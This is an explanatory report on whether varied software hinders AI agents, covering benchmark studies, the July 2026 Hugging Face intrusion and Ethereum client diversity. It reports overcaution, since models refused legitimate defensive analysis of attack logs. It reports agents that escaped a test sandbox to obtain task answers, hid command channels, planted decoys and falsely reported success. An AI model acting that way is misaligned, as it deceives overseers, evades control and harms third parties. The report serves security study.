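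An agent with a high benchmark score may still do worse in a particular office. Benchmark designers usually start every attempt from the same software image, a saved copy of a machine with the right versions already installed. The accounts are clean, the tools are well known, and the menus stay where they were. In one of the hundred accounting offices, the agent might have to deal with a five-year-old release of the accounting program, a pop-up about an expired licence, and a decade of similarly named folders.

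Web benchmarks are also limited by the kind of site they use. Some use stored pages, and *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) points out that an agent there can only follow a recorded route. Others use working replicas, but they cover few modern sites because these are hard to copy in full. Live sites avoid both limits but keep changing. *WebForge* (2026) cites a check in which 12% of sampled tasks from one web benchmark had expired within a year.

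An agent may also complete a task once and fail when it repeats the same task, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note. One failure on an unfamiliar system is therefore weak evidence that the system caused it, and researchers need many tasks or repeated runs to measure a transfer gap.

### The same task in different software

Old releases of a program are useful for testing agents because they do much the same job through different commands. In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) gave agents 255 tasks in six desktop programs and ran each task on four releases. The agents worked through each program's programming interface, the set of commands it offers to other software. The researchers kept the agent, time limit and automatic check the same across releases, and used only tasks that all four releases could do.

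Both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest in all six programs. The largest difference was in QGIS, a map-making program, where Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 33% of the tasks on the oldest release and 65% on the newest. One task was to colour a map of countries by GDP, in bands of equal width. On the oldest release, the agent had to build eleven bands by hand, and it failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. The newest release has a single command for this, and the agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 input tokens.

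The version of a program can thus halve an agent's success rate. Unfamiliarity may not be the cause, because the newer releases had clearer descriptions and more convenient commands, although the models may also have seen more about them in training. Success rates might differ much less between two equally well-designed rival programs. The percentages also overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts worked.

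In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of familiarity. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs modelled on different eras of the web, with the same content and tasks throughout. Design 1 is the oldest, design 5 resembles current websites, and design 6 is mostly a minimal version. The researchers tested a small language model, Qwen-3 4B, with and without extra training on some of the designs.

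| Extra training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| On design 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| On designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on one design barely helped on that design and made the model worse on most of the others, roughly in proportion to how different they were. Training on five designs helped on all six, including the one the model had never seen. Lukáš and colleagues found a similar contrast between trained attack agents and a general language model. Variety seems to be a serious obstacle for specialised agents and a modest one for general agents that read a page's code. Design variety affected a related model much more. That model worked from screenshots with the controls marked, and its success rate ranged from 21.4% on one design to 2.6%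 on another. Both models were small, and people solved 97% of the same tasks.

### Appearance, structure and content

Two web pages that look alike can be very different for an agent, which often reads the page's underlying code instead of the image on the screen. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) built sixty common page elements, such as menus, sliders and dialog boxes, in plain HTML and again with eight popular libraries of ready-made parts. A mid-range model completed 91% of the tasks with plain HTML and between 68% and 87% with the libraries. It tended to fail where choices appeared only after a click, or where the code did not specify a control's purpose or state.

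Changing only the look made hardly any difference. Across sixteen visual themes, agents that read the code completed 99.5% of the tasks, the same share as with the original look. Agents that used screenshots with the controls already marked completed 92%, down from 94% with the original. Restyling a website therefore adds almost nothing to the variety an agent has to deal with, while changing its component library may add a good deal without customers noticing.

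Earlier agents were more sensitive to changes in an app's appearance and content. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in apps with varied looks and content. The small model Kimi-VL succeeded 63% of the time on the version of the apps where it did best and 4% on the one where it did worst. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75%. But some versions contained deliberately misleading text, so part of this variation reflects how easily the agents were deceived.

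The data inside a program can affect an agent's success even when the program is identical. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (Park, Shim and Gong, 2026) tested six small open models on the same requests, using phones filled with different users' posts, orders and other content. Success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points between users. The models completed about half of the tasks on average, but only 17% to 26% of the tasks worked for every user. Some gap between these figures would appear even if the phones were identical, because agents also fail at random. The agents often chose the wrong item when the right one was among the user's own content. Two offices that use the same accounting program with different client files are therefore slightly different environments for an agent.

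Agents on real computers also face interruptions. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added pop-ups, delays, misleading labels and similar nuisances to web pages and phone apps. Five web and desktop agents, running on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, lost between 14% and 43% of their successes. Across all the agents tested, changes in timing reduced successes by 35% and changes in appearance by 16%, which again suggests that appearance matters least. Each attempt was limited to ten steps, so an agent that used several to close a pop-up could fail at a task it was able to do. Because the same pop-up could appear in every office, these results are more about bad conditions than about differences between systems.

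### Installing unfamiliar software

Most benchmarks start after somebody has installed everything. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the installation itself. They chose 51 published research projects, some more than a decade old. For each project, they gave the agent the paper, the code, an almost empty Linux machine and between 10 and 60 minutes to get the software working. A hidden check then ran a short version of an experiment from the paper. The researchers' own installation scripts passed the check on all 51 projects.

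Of the 51 projects, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 47%, and GPT-5.4-Mini, the weakest of the five models, on 8%. At least one model succeeded on 32 projects. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so these figures reflect agents of early 2026 rather than a lasting limit.

The obstacles were often the kind that software diversity creates. One storage program from 2011 relied on library functions that no longer exist. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line replacement, changed eight other files and got the program running, while GPT-5.4-Mini stopped after making the easy substitutions. The five models' average success rate was 20% on the ten oldest projects and 31% on the newer ones. Half of the oldest projects needed repairs of this kind, compared with 3 of the 41 newer ones.

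But in 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped before it reached a limit on time or steps, and in 60 of those it reported success. In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex stopped after a small part of the software worked on a toy example, although the agent had never installed a package that the paper's experiment needed. Stopping too early is mainly an error of judgement about when the job is done, and an agent can make it on a familiar machine too.

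*DeployBench* does not show how much of the failure comes from unfamiliar software, because it did not include the same experiments on machines with everything installed. That comparison would have shown how many failures would have happened anyway. The 102 early stops suggest that software diversity may not explain the whole shortfall.

An attack agent may get clearer feedback than an agent installing research software, because it can usually confirm with one command that it has taken control of a machine. The installing agent has to work out what a successful installation looks like. ARTEMIS's false reports on the university network show that attack agents also misjudge their success, though perhaps less often when the goal is this easy to check.

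### Replicas and live websites

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web tasks on simulated sites, compares three models' performance on those tasks with their performance on 70 similar tasks written for live websites.

| Sites | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 3.4% | 36.8% | 48.3% |
| Live | 5.7% | 24.3% | 31.4% |

The two stronger models succeeded about a third less often on live sites. The gap between the two kinds of site grew from zero for GPT-4o to 17 percentage points for GPT-5, but GPT-4o succeeded too rarely for a large gap to be possible. A gap measured in percentage points can therefore grow while agents improve on both kinds of site.

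The comparison cannot show that unfamiliar design caused the loss, because the live tasks were different and may have been harder. Many live sites also block agents for security reasons, and more skill at using menus would not fix that lack of permission. Content on the live sites changed often enough to make some answers hard to check. A better test would copy a set of live sites, run the same tasks on the copies and the originals on the same day, and count blocked attempts separately.

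### Passing the tests and doing the job

An automatic score can also mislead when the environment is familiar. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked people who maintain open-source projects to review code changes written by agents. An early study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the changes METR reviewed by hand was ready to use.

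METR (2026) later studied agents from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. After correcting for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions, it found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agents' changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Many of the rejected changes did not fix the underlying problem, so the maintainers were not just objecting to style.

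The two results do not form a trend, because the later study included agents older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and used different tasks and reviewers. According to a daily.dev summary of the later study, quality as judged by maintainers may be improving more slowly than test scores, although the evidence for this is weaker. METR also warns that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. It does not regard the result as a basic limit on what the models can do.

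Software diversity could explain part of this shortfall. Every project has its own conventions about where code belongs and how to write it, and a newcomer has to learn them. An agent might write the same sort of code for two projects and have it accepted by one and rejected by the other. METR's results do not separate such cases from code that any project would reject, so they cannot be used to estimate how much of the shortfall comes from diversity.

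Automatic scoring also makes errors that count against agents. OpenAI points out that tests written to check one fix can reject another that works equally well. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) classified 3,267 cases in which test scripts and an AI judge disagreed about an agent's work. The scripts were too strict in 36% of cases and too lenient in 27%, and the scoring broke down in another 33%. Using an AI judge may not solve this problem, since GPT-4o agreed with people only 68% of the time in a study of web agents that *WebForge* cites.

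These scoring errors affect the measured transfer gap only if they are more common on one system than on another. If a test wrongly passes a tenth of all attempts in both offices, it overstates the agent's ability in both but leaves the difference between them roughly right.

### Unclear requests, missing rules and wrong descriptions

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) directly compared several possible causes of failure by changing them one at a time. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from banking, consulting and law, and 25 tasks that involve several software applications. Each change affected only one of four things: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work, or the descriptions of the agent's tools. The researchers removed necessary information, added irrelevant information or added false information. The agent could still get any removed information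 by asking for it.

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the professional tasks and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the software tasks. On the software tasks, removing information from the user's request did by far the most harm, but this makes the goal unclear, which would cause trouble on any computer. On the professional tasks, changes to the written procedures did the most harm. Differences in staff procedure between offices could have a similar effect, although an unusual procedure should do less harm than a wrong one.

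Changes to tool descriptions are the closest equivalent to a different system. In a separate analysis of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, falsely describing a tool lowered success by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5 and adding a nonexistent one lowered it by 4. Xu and colleagues explain the larger drop by saying that a missing tool is obvious, while a falsely described one still runs and produces no error message. Each group contained about twenty cases, and the tasks differed between groups, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

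Agents seldom noticed the problem. Xu and colleagues read 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks it had completed before the change, and in 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong. To adapt, an agent needs some sign that its expectations are wrong, so a difference that gives no sign can hinder it more than one that blocks it outright. The same failure to notice problems probably made the deception that Roh and colleagues planted more effective.

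The effects of missing permissions and long tasks are harder to separate from those of unfamiliar systems. *WebForge* cites a benchmark in which the completion rate fell by more than a third, from 24.3% to 15.0%, when agents also had to obey the organisation's rules. None of these studies varied task length while holding everything else constant. A different program often makes a task longer, as when eleven bands had to be made by hand in QGIS, and in such cases the added length is part of why agents do worse.

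In the studies by Wu, Tao and Guo, by Ishmam and Marino, and by Gao, the request, the permissions and the check stayed the same, so a loss can be attributed to the software. Losses were close to zero when only the visual theme changed, about half on the oldest release of QGIS, and nearly nine tenths for the small model that worked from screenshots. In none of these studies did a general-purpose agent go from reliable success to complete failure across a whole set of tasks, which fits the weak hypothesis better than the strong one. However, some individual tasks did become impossible within the budget, and the average loss can understate the effect on a person who needs one of them.

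### Better models and shared connections

*AgentPerturb* gives some support to the view that these problems will pass as models improve. The three models that ranked highest on a general index of ability, Kimi-K3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, lost on average 8% of their score on the professional tasks and 17% on the software tasks, while the other seven lost 27% and 35%. But the link between ability and robustness was weak, and with ten models it could be chance. Newer versions were also not always more robust. GLM-5.2 lost a smaller share of its score than GLM-5.1 on the professional tasks (27% against 41%) but a larger share on the software tasks (56% against 22%).

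The other reply is that software is becoming easier for agents to connect to. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for describing to agents which operations a program offers and how to call them, so an agent does not need to find the right button in each program. However, MCP does not determine which operations a program offers. Of two accounting programs that use it, one may approve an invoice in a single operation while the other needs five. MCP also does not ensure that operations are described well, and an inaccurate description is just as misleading in a standard format.

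Wu, Tao and Guo tested how much a more uniform interface helps agents. Their system, ANIS, examines an installed program, generates a set of commands in one consistent style and keeps only those that work. Agents can use the basic commands through MCP or a text terminal. They compared ANIS with the programs' own interfaces and with CLI-Anything, another tool that generates commands. The table gives results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 368 tasks in eight programs, including FreeCAD, a design program for engineers.

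| Interface | All programs | QGIS | FreeCAD | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own | 68.5% | 68.5% | 96.8% | 84,400 |
| CLI-Anything | 17.4% | 13.0% | 45.2% | 67,000 |
| ANIS | 74.5% | 81.5% | 77.4% | 21,200 |

ANIS cut token use by three quarters but raised the success rate by only six points. Much of an agent's extra work with an unfamiliar interface is apparently finding its way around, and a uniform interface removes most of that work. On FreeCAD the agent did worse with ANIS, partly because some necessary commands were missing. Missing commands also explain nearly all of CLI-Anything's failures. A standard interface that covers only part of a program can therefore be much worse than the awkward one it replaces.

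Intruders would benefit from these savings too. If all hundred accounting offices let agents reach their records through the same standard operations, an attacker could use one routine in any office where he had a stolen login, whichever accounting program it had bought. The offices' software would be as varied as before, but the connection to it would be the same everywhere. Each office would still control who may use that connection and for what, so permissions would have to provide the protection that unfamiliar menus used to give by accident.

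## AI-driven intrusions into production systems

A production system is one that an organisation's customers or staff depend on, as opposed to a test network or a replica. By late 2026, AI agents had broken into several. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, because both Hugging Face and the company that ran the agents published accounts of it.

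### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents left the isolated test environment and reached the internet. OpenAI writes in its technical report that agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks, and tried to get them. An internal research model trained to be persistent did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

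Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of 163 an hour. The daily totals come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Setting up a base on an outside machine |
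| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring, and collecting exposed user credentials |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Running commands on Hugging Face's servers and spreading from there |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching further internal systems and copying private data |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying more data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

The agents ran commands on 41 workers, the server programs that process datasets. They took full control of at least one production machine, gained administrator-level access to other groups of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to this wider access in less than 13 hours. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the tests. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

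AI also helped to catch the agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security alerts, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also changed the alert system so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day. The agents did most of their work over a weekend, so an earlier warning may have waited for somebody to read it.

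OpenAI found out a week later. On 19 July its monitoring raised an alert about other agent activity, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the same outside account in its own investigation. OpenAI stopped the tests and disclosed its role on 21 July. On 27 June it had received an alert about earlier agent activity, but on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop.

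### Standard products and local obstacles

The agents got in through Hugging Face's own code for loading datasets. Parts of that code relied on a common scientific file format and a common template tool, but the pipeline as a whole was specific to the company, so the agents probably had no ready-made attack for it. But the first flaw they exploited gave them secret credentials and the worker's source code, which they could read to learn how the system worked.

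Later steps relied on standard cloud services and other products that thousands of companies use, such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines. Hugging Face described the sequence as "a standard escalation shape". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the techniques as mundane and only the autonomy as new, and attributes most of the progress after the initial break-in to exposed service credentials. An agent that can already use Kubernetes has much less to learn at each new company that runs it.

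The agents did meet obstacles that came from the way this particular network was set up.

| Obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The agents' outside base had no direct connection to Hugging Face's internal machines | They passed commands and results through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site |
| The usual lookup of network addresses got in the way | An agent wrote a small workaround |
| Network rules protected the code repositories | The agents used stolen credentials to join the company's private network |
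| One set of temporary credentials covered only one machine | The system refused that agent's wider requests |

Willison (2026), a programmer who read the timeline, cited the address lookup as an example of the agent's ingenuity. It also shows that differences in configuration may only delay an agent slightly. The narrow credentials were more effective because rewriting could not expand the permissions they gave. But they stopped only one GPT-5.6 agent, and agents running the research model found more powerful credentials by other routes.

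The 41 workers are a small case of monoculture. They did the same job and apparently ran the same code, so a method that worked on one worked on the others. After the research model had used an attack on one worker, a GPT-5.6 agent reproduced it on another. Different loading software on half of the workers might have kept the agents out of that half. It would have done less to prevent the administrator-level access, which depended on credentials, as moves between machines did in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Uniformity also helped the defenders, who could repair the flaw once and apply the repair everywhere.

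### How many attempts failed

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Hugging Face said most of the 17,600 actions "failed" and "went nowhere". That means at least 8,800 failures. This fits the weak hypothesis that differences between systems make some of agents' attempts fail, although some of the failures must have come from ordinary security or the agents' own mistakes.

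No one can calculate a success rate per attempt from this figure, because an action might be an attack, a command to list files or an answer submitted to the test. Some actions took place on the agents' outside base, where Hugging Face had no defences. A Hugging Face engineer told Fortune that every destructive cloud command used a setting that only simulates the result, so even an action that worked might have changed nothing.

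The agents lost little when an attempt failed, but the failures made the defenders' work harder. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's explanation that thousands of failed paths hid the successful one. This complicates the earlier formula, which treats every failed attempt as another chance to catch the attacker. Suppose that 2,000 of the failures were visible to Hugging Face and that each had a 1 in 500 chance of getting the agents removed. The agents would have had about a 2% chance of avoiding removal. Either far fewer failures were visible, or each one was much less likely to bring a response. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that many intrusion response plans implicitly assume an attacker who tires of failed attempts, which an agent does not.

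### Records and inference

Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from its own logs and the agents' logs on the outside machine. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and the company decoded most of it. These records support the times, the commands and the list of affected workers fairly directly. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, notes that both companies describe the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. Hugging Face inferred this motive and introduced it with "we believe".

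A victim can tell little about the agent attacking it. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model it had faced, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a freely available one. The main attacker was a model that OpenAI had never released. Hugging Face's timeline also refers to "the agent", but OpenAI's records show many agents in separate test runs, which left notes for one another and reused each other's discoveries. Someone who read only Hugging Face's account might think that one agent had done all this on one budget. SANS adds that the agents left partly invented evidence, and Hugging Face had to separate real damage from decoys.

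The investigation depended on having a second model available. Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. If all their tools had relied on one company's models, that company's safety policy would have blocked them all. This is a reason to diversify defensive tools, whether or not varied servers keep agents out.

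None of these records can show how a company with different software would have fared against the same agents, so it is speculation to claim that Hugging Face's choice of products made the intrusion possible or that other products would have prevented it.

### A campaign against thirty organisations

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to *Twenty Minutes* (Pico, 2026), Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

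Anthropic reported that only a small number of these intrusions succeeded. Claude also sometimes invented findings, such as logins that did not work, and the operators lost time checking them. ARTEMIS made the same kind of mistake on the university network. An attacker who can't trust the agent's reports has to employ people to verify them, which reduces the savings from using an agent.

Thirty large organisations in several industries must have had different systems, and most of them kept the agent out. This looks like evidence for the strong hypothesis, but there are at least three other explanations. The targets may have been well defended, Claude's mistakes may have ruined attacks that were otherwise possible, and Anthropic closed the accounts, which may have cut some attacks short. The models are also a year old, and OpenAI's agents in July 2026 needed no human operators.

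### Official assessments in late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the most useful official assessment, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on 24 November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes it at length. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software built for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones.

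The agents exploited no new weaknesses, and their tools gave a typical attacker no ability beyond what he could already have had. They were faster and cheaper than people without such tools, searched exhaustively and learned immediately from failures. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Faisal (2026) adds in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use.

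The NCSC was most worried about Artex, apparently the same system that Roh and colleagues tested. Attackers reportedly used it in an October incident that compromised the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

Software diversity would do little against most of these attacks. The NCSC's examples are a forgotten key or an unprotected interface, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found by an agent in minutes. A key left in a public place gives access to its system regardless of the vendor. Owners used to be protected because nobody looked for these mistakes, but exhaustive search removes that protection from both common and rare systems.

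The NCSC also forecasts that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Old systems would then lose whatever safety they got from being neglected by attackers. Carlini and colleagues predicted something similar for rare programs. However, the industrial devices that Dodson and colleagues tracked went largely unattacked for years after similar warnings.

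Official statements on how much attacks had increased seem to conflict. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote on 22 September that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported much the same on 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC announced a marked rise. The statements are compatible if AI-assisted attacks rose from a low level while total attacks rose less than the number of known flaws. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC expects attackers to work faster, more efficiently and at larger scale, but not to change their goals.

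A week later, the NCSC took a more urgent tone in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December in response to AISI's Zero Energy result. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours. The advice follows from a laboratory result and does not report new intrusions.

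### How far agents could spread

Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, replied that this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the attack would work, how the agents would stay on the machines or how they would escape the police.

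Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that the most capable models cannot copy themselves onto ordinary office computers because they run only on very expensive specialised machines, nearly all of them in data centres. He is probably right about those models, but this limits where an agent can run, not what it can attack. OpenAI's models did not need to move onto Hugging Face's computers to control them. Guan and colleagues' worm could carry its own model only because it used a much smaller one.

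A model that stays in one data centre is vulnerable because its owner can switch it off once somebody notices what it is doing. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the intrusion until a week after it ended.

### Attacks that leave no public record

Suppose an agent tries to break into 1,000 companies and succeeds at 50. Thirty of the victims discover the intrusion, and ten of them publish an account. The public record then contains ten successes and no failures, although the agent reached only 5% of its targets. If the other 950 companies were safe because their systems were unusual, diversity stopped 95% of the attempts, but the public record doesn't show it.

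The record may also understate how skilful agents are, because it omits the 20 victims who noticed nothing, and they may have met the most skilful ones. The NCSC describes AI-assisted attacks as noisy and unoriginal, but it is most likely to see the noisy ones. The Hugging Face agents used flaws that were new to the company they attacked, so agents do not exploit only old flaws.

In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Most of the known incidents involving the leading AI companies' models are public because the companies disclosed them, but a criminal would have no reason to disclose a similar intrusion by their own agent.

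Counting failures usually requires records from the attacker's side. Hugging Face had an unusually full list of failed actions because it recovered the agents' own logs. Anthropic knew there were about thirty targets because its model was carrying out the attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents also tried various other attacks that failed. A list of the targets of those failed attacks, with the software each one ran and the number of attempts before the agents gave up, would be better evidence about the effect of software diversity than another detailed account of a success.

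Even the AI companies' own records are selective. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and knew enough about to study. An account whose user tried a few systems and gave up was less likely to qualify. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to write malicious software and 6.5%, or about 54 accounts, used it to move through networks they had already entered. Those 54 would be the most informative about unfamiliar systems. The firm adds that Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models. No AI company has logs of what agents running on open models tried, and the firm says more sophisticated attackers may choose those models to avoid being watched.

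## The cost and practice of keeping systems diverse

In two parts of the internet's infrastructure, operators deliberately run several programs that do the same job and can see what happens when one fails. This allows a comparison that is missing from intrusion records.

### A second program for the root servers

The root name servers are the starting point for turning internet names into numerical addresses. *Root-server switches from BIND to NSD*, a Slashdot forum post by A Sorry End (2003), reports that all 13 had run one program, BIND, since October 1990, which made them a monoculture.

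RIPE NCC, which runs the root server K-Root, worked with the Dutch laboratory NLnet Labs on NSD, a replacement program written from scratch. RIPE NCC contributed requirements, design advice and laboratory tests, according to a history of the root servers quoted on a mailing list of ICANN (2016), the body that coordinates internet names. NSD went into service on K-Root in February 2003.

In conference slides, NLnet Labs (2002) listed "code diversity" and "bug diversity" among its goals for the name server program NSD. It kept the program to 5,684 lines by leaving out functions that root servers do not need, such as looking up names on a user's behalf. By 2006, several registries that run top-level domains also used NSD (*NSD version 3.0 released*, 2006).

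The conditions were unusually good for diversity because the job is narrow, a public standard defines it, and the program is free. Different organisations run the root servers, so each can specialise in one program while the system stays varied. A hundred accounting offices could do the same with their file servers, but a single office that wanted to run two programs would have to learn both.

### How Ethereum spreads its risk

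Ethereum, a network that records transactions in a shared ledger, uses diversity on a larger scale. Separate teams write competing programs, called clients, to one specification. Each full participant needs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which agrees with other computers on the next block of transactions. Validators deposit ether, the network's currency, and vote on blocks. Once two thirds of them have voted for a block, it is final and users can rely on it.

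Ethereum's guide *Client diversity* recommends keeping every client below a third of the network. According to the guide, a fault in a consensus client with more than a third could stop blocks from becoming final. A faulty client with two thirds could make an invalid version of the ledger final, and validators that had voted for it might lose their deposits. The guide's October 2025 figures for client shares are estimates because some clients are hard to tell apart from outside.

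| Execution client | Share | Consensus client | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geth | 41% | Lighthouse | 43% |
| Nethermind | 38% | Prysm | 31% |
| Besu | 16% | Teku | 14% |
| Erigon | 3% | Nimbus | 9% |
| Reth | 2% | Others | 4% |

By these figures, a single flaw that let an attacker disable Geth, Nethermind or Lighthouse could stop finality. To make an invalid ledger final, the attacker would need to fool two large clients in the same way. That is an obstacle to a fixed exploit, but AI tools already find flaws in these programs. DL News reports that an AI tool made by Octane Security found a serious bug in Nethermind, and that the developers repaired it before anyone exploited it.

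Diversity has helped Ethereum withstand at least one deliberate attack. In 2016, attackers made Geth, then the dominant client, perform a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. Other clients lacked this weakness and kept the network running while Geth's developers fixed it.

### When a client fails

Ethereum's accidents show how much depends on the share of the network that fails together.

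| Date | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Prysm and Teku | Finality stopped twice, for up to about an hour |
| January 2024 | Nethermind, 8% of validators | Those validators were offline for up to four hours |
| February 2025, test network | Geth, Nethermind and Besu, together more than two thirds | Most validators voted for an invalid block, and finality stopped for a long time |
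| December 2025 | Prysm | 18.5% of blocks were missing, but finality continued |

Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug* reports that about 84% of validators ran Geth in January 2024. The same fault in Geth would therefore have stopped finality.

The December 2025 fault came closer to stopping finality. Prysm's developers report in Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* that votes from computers that had fallen behind the network made Prysm repeat demanding calculations, in some cases more than 700 times at once. Over about four and a half hours, validators missed 248 of 1,344 blocks and lost about 382 ether in rewards. Participation fell to 75%, about eight percentage points above the level at which finality stops. Data Always (2025), in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers*, confirms that finality never stopped and puts the peak share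 of missed blocks above 30%.

In May 2023 a similar fault did more damage because it affected Teku as well as Prysm. The two programs were written by different teams, but both used a lot of computing power to process the same kind of old vote. Participation fell to 31%, even though Prysm had about 33% of the network. Lighthouse discarded these votes and kept working. Offchain Labs notes that discarding them would have been worse if the network had split into rival versions, so each design protects against a situation that the other handles badly. This kind of diversity helps a network more than having two programs that fail under the same conditions.

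The test-network failure came from a shared configuration error, not from how the teams wrote their code. Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident* that Geth, Nethermind and Besu, though different software, all had the same wrong value for one address in their settings. Their developers found the error within an hour and soon corrected it, but by then most validators had voted for the invalid block. Lighthouse, which did not have the error, still got stuck on the wrong version of the ledger, and its disk use grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte.

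### The upkeep

Every additional client needs its own developers, security checks and updates. Cantina's *Ethereum Pectra Upgrade* describes a competition with a $2 million prize pool to find flaws in several clients before an upgrade. EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026) reports that the Teku team receives roughly 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year, and that this number has risen sharply as AI gets better at finding flaws. Consensys, which develops Teku and Besu, thinks this workload could cause mistakes.

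*The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation's security team ran groups of AI agents on the network's code. Most of the reports were wrong, duplicates or out of scope, and checking them took far more work than producing them. Reports on less-explored code held up more often than reports on heavily audited code. A rarely used client may therefore have more undiscovered flaws than a popular one, which would make it less useful as protection against the popular one's flaws. One confirmed bug, in a networking component that consensus clients rely on, let an outsider crash the software remotely. Shared components like this can expose different clients to the same flaw.

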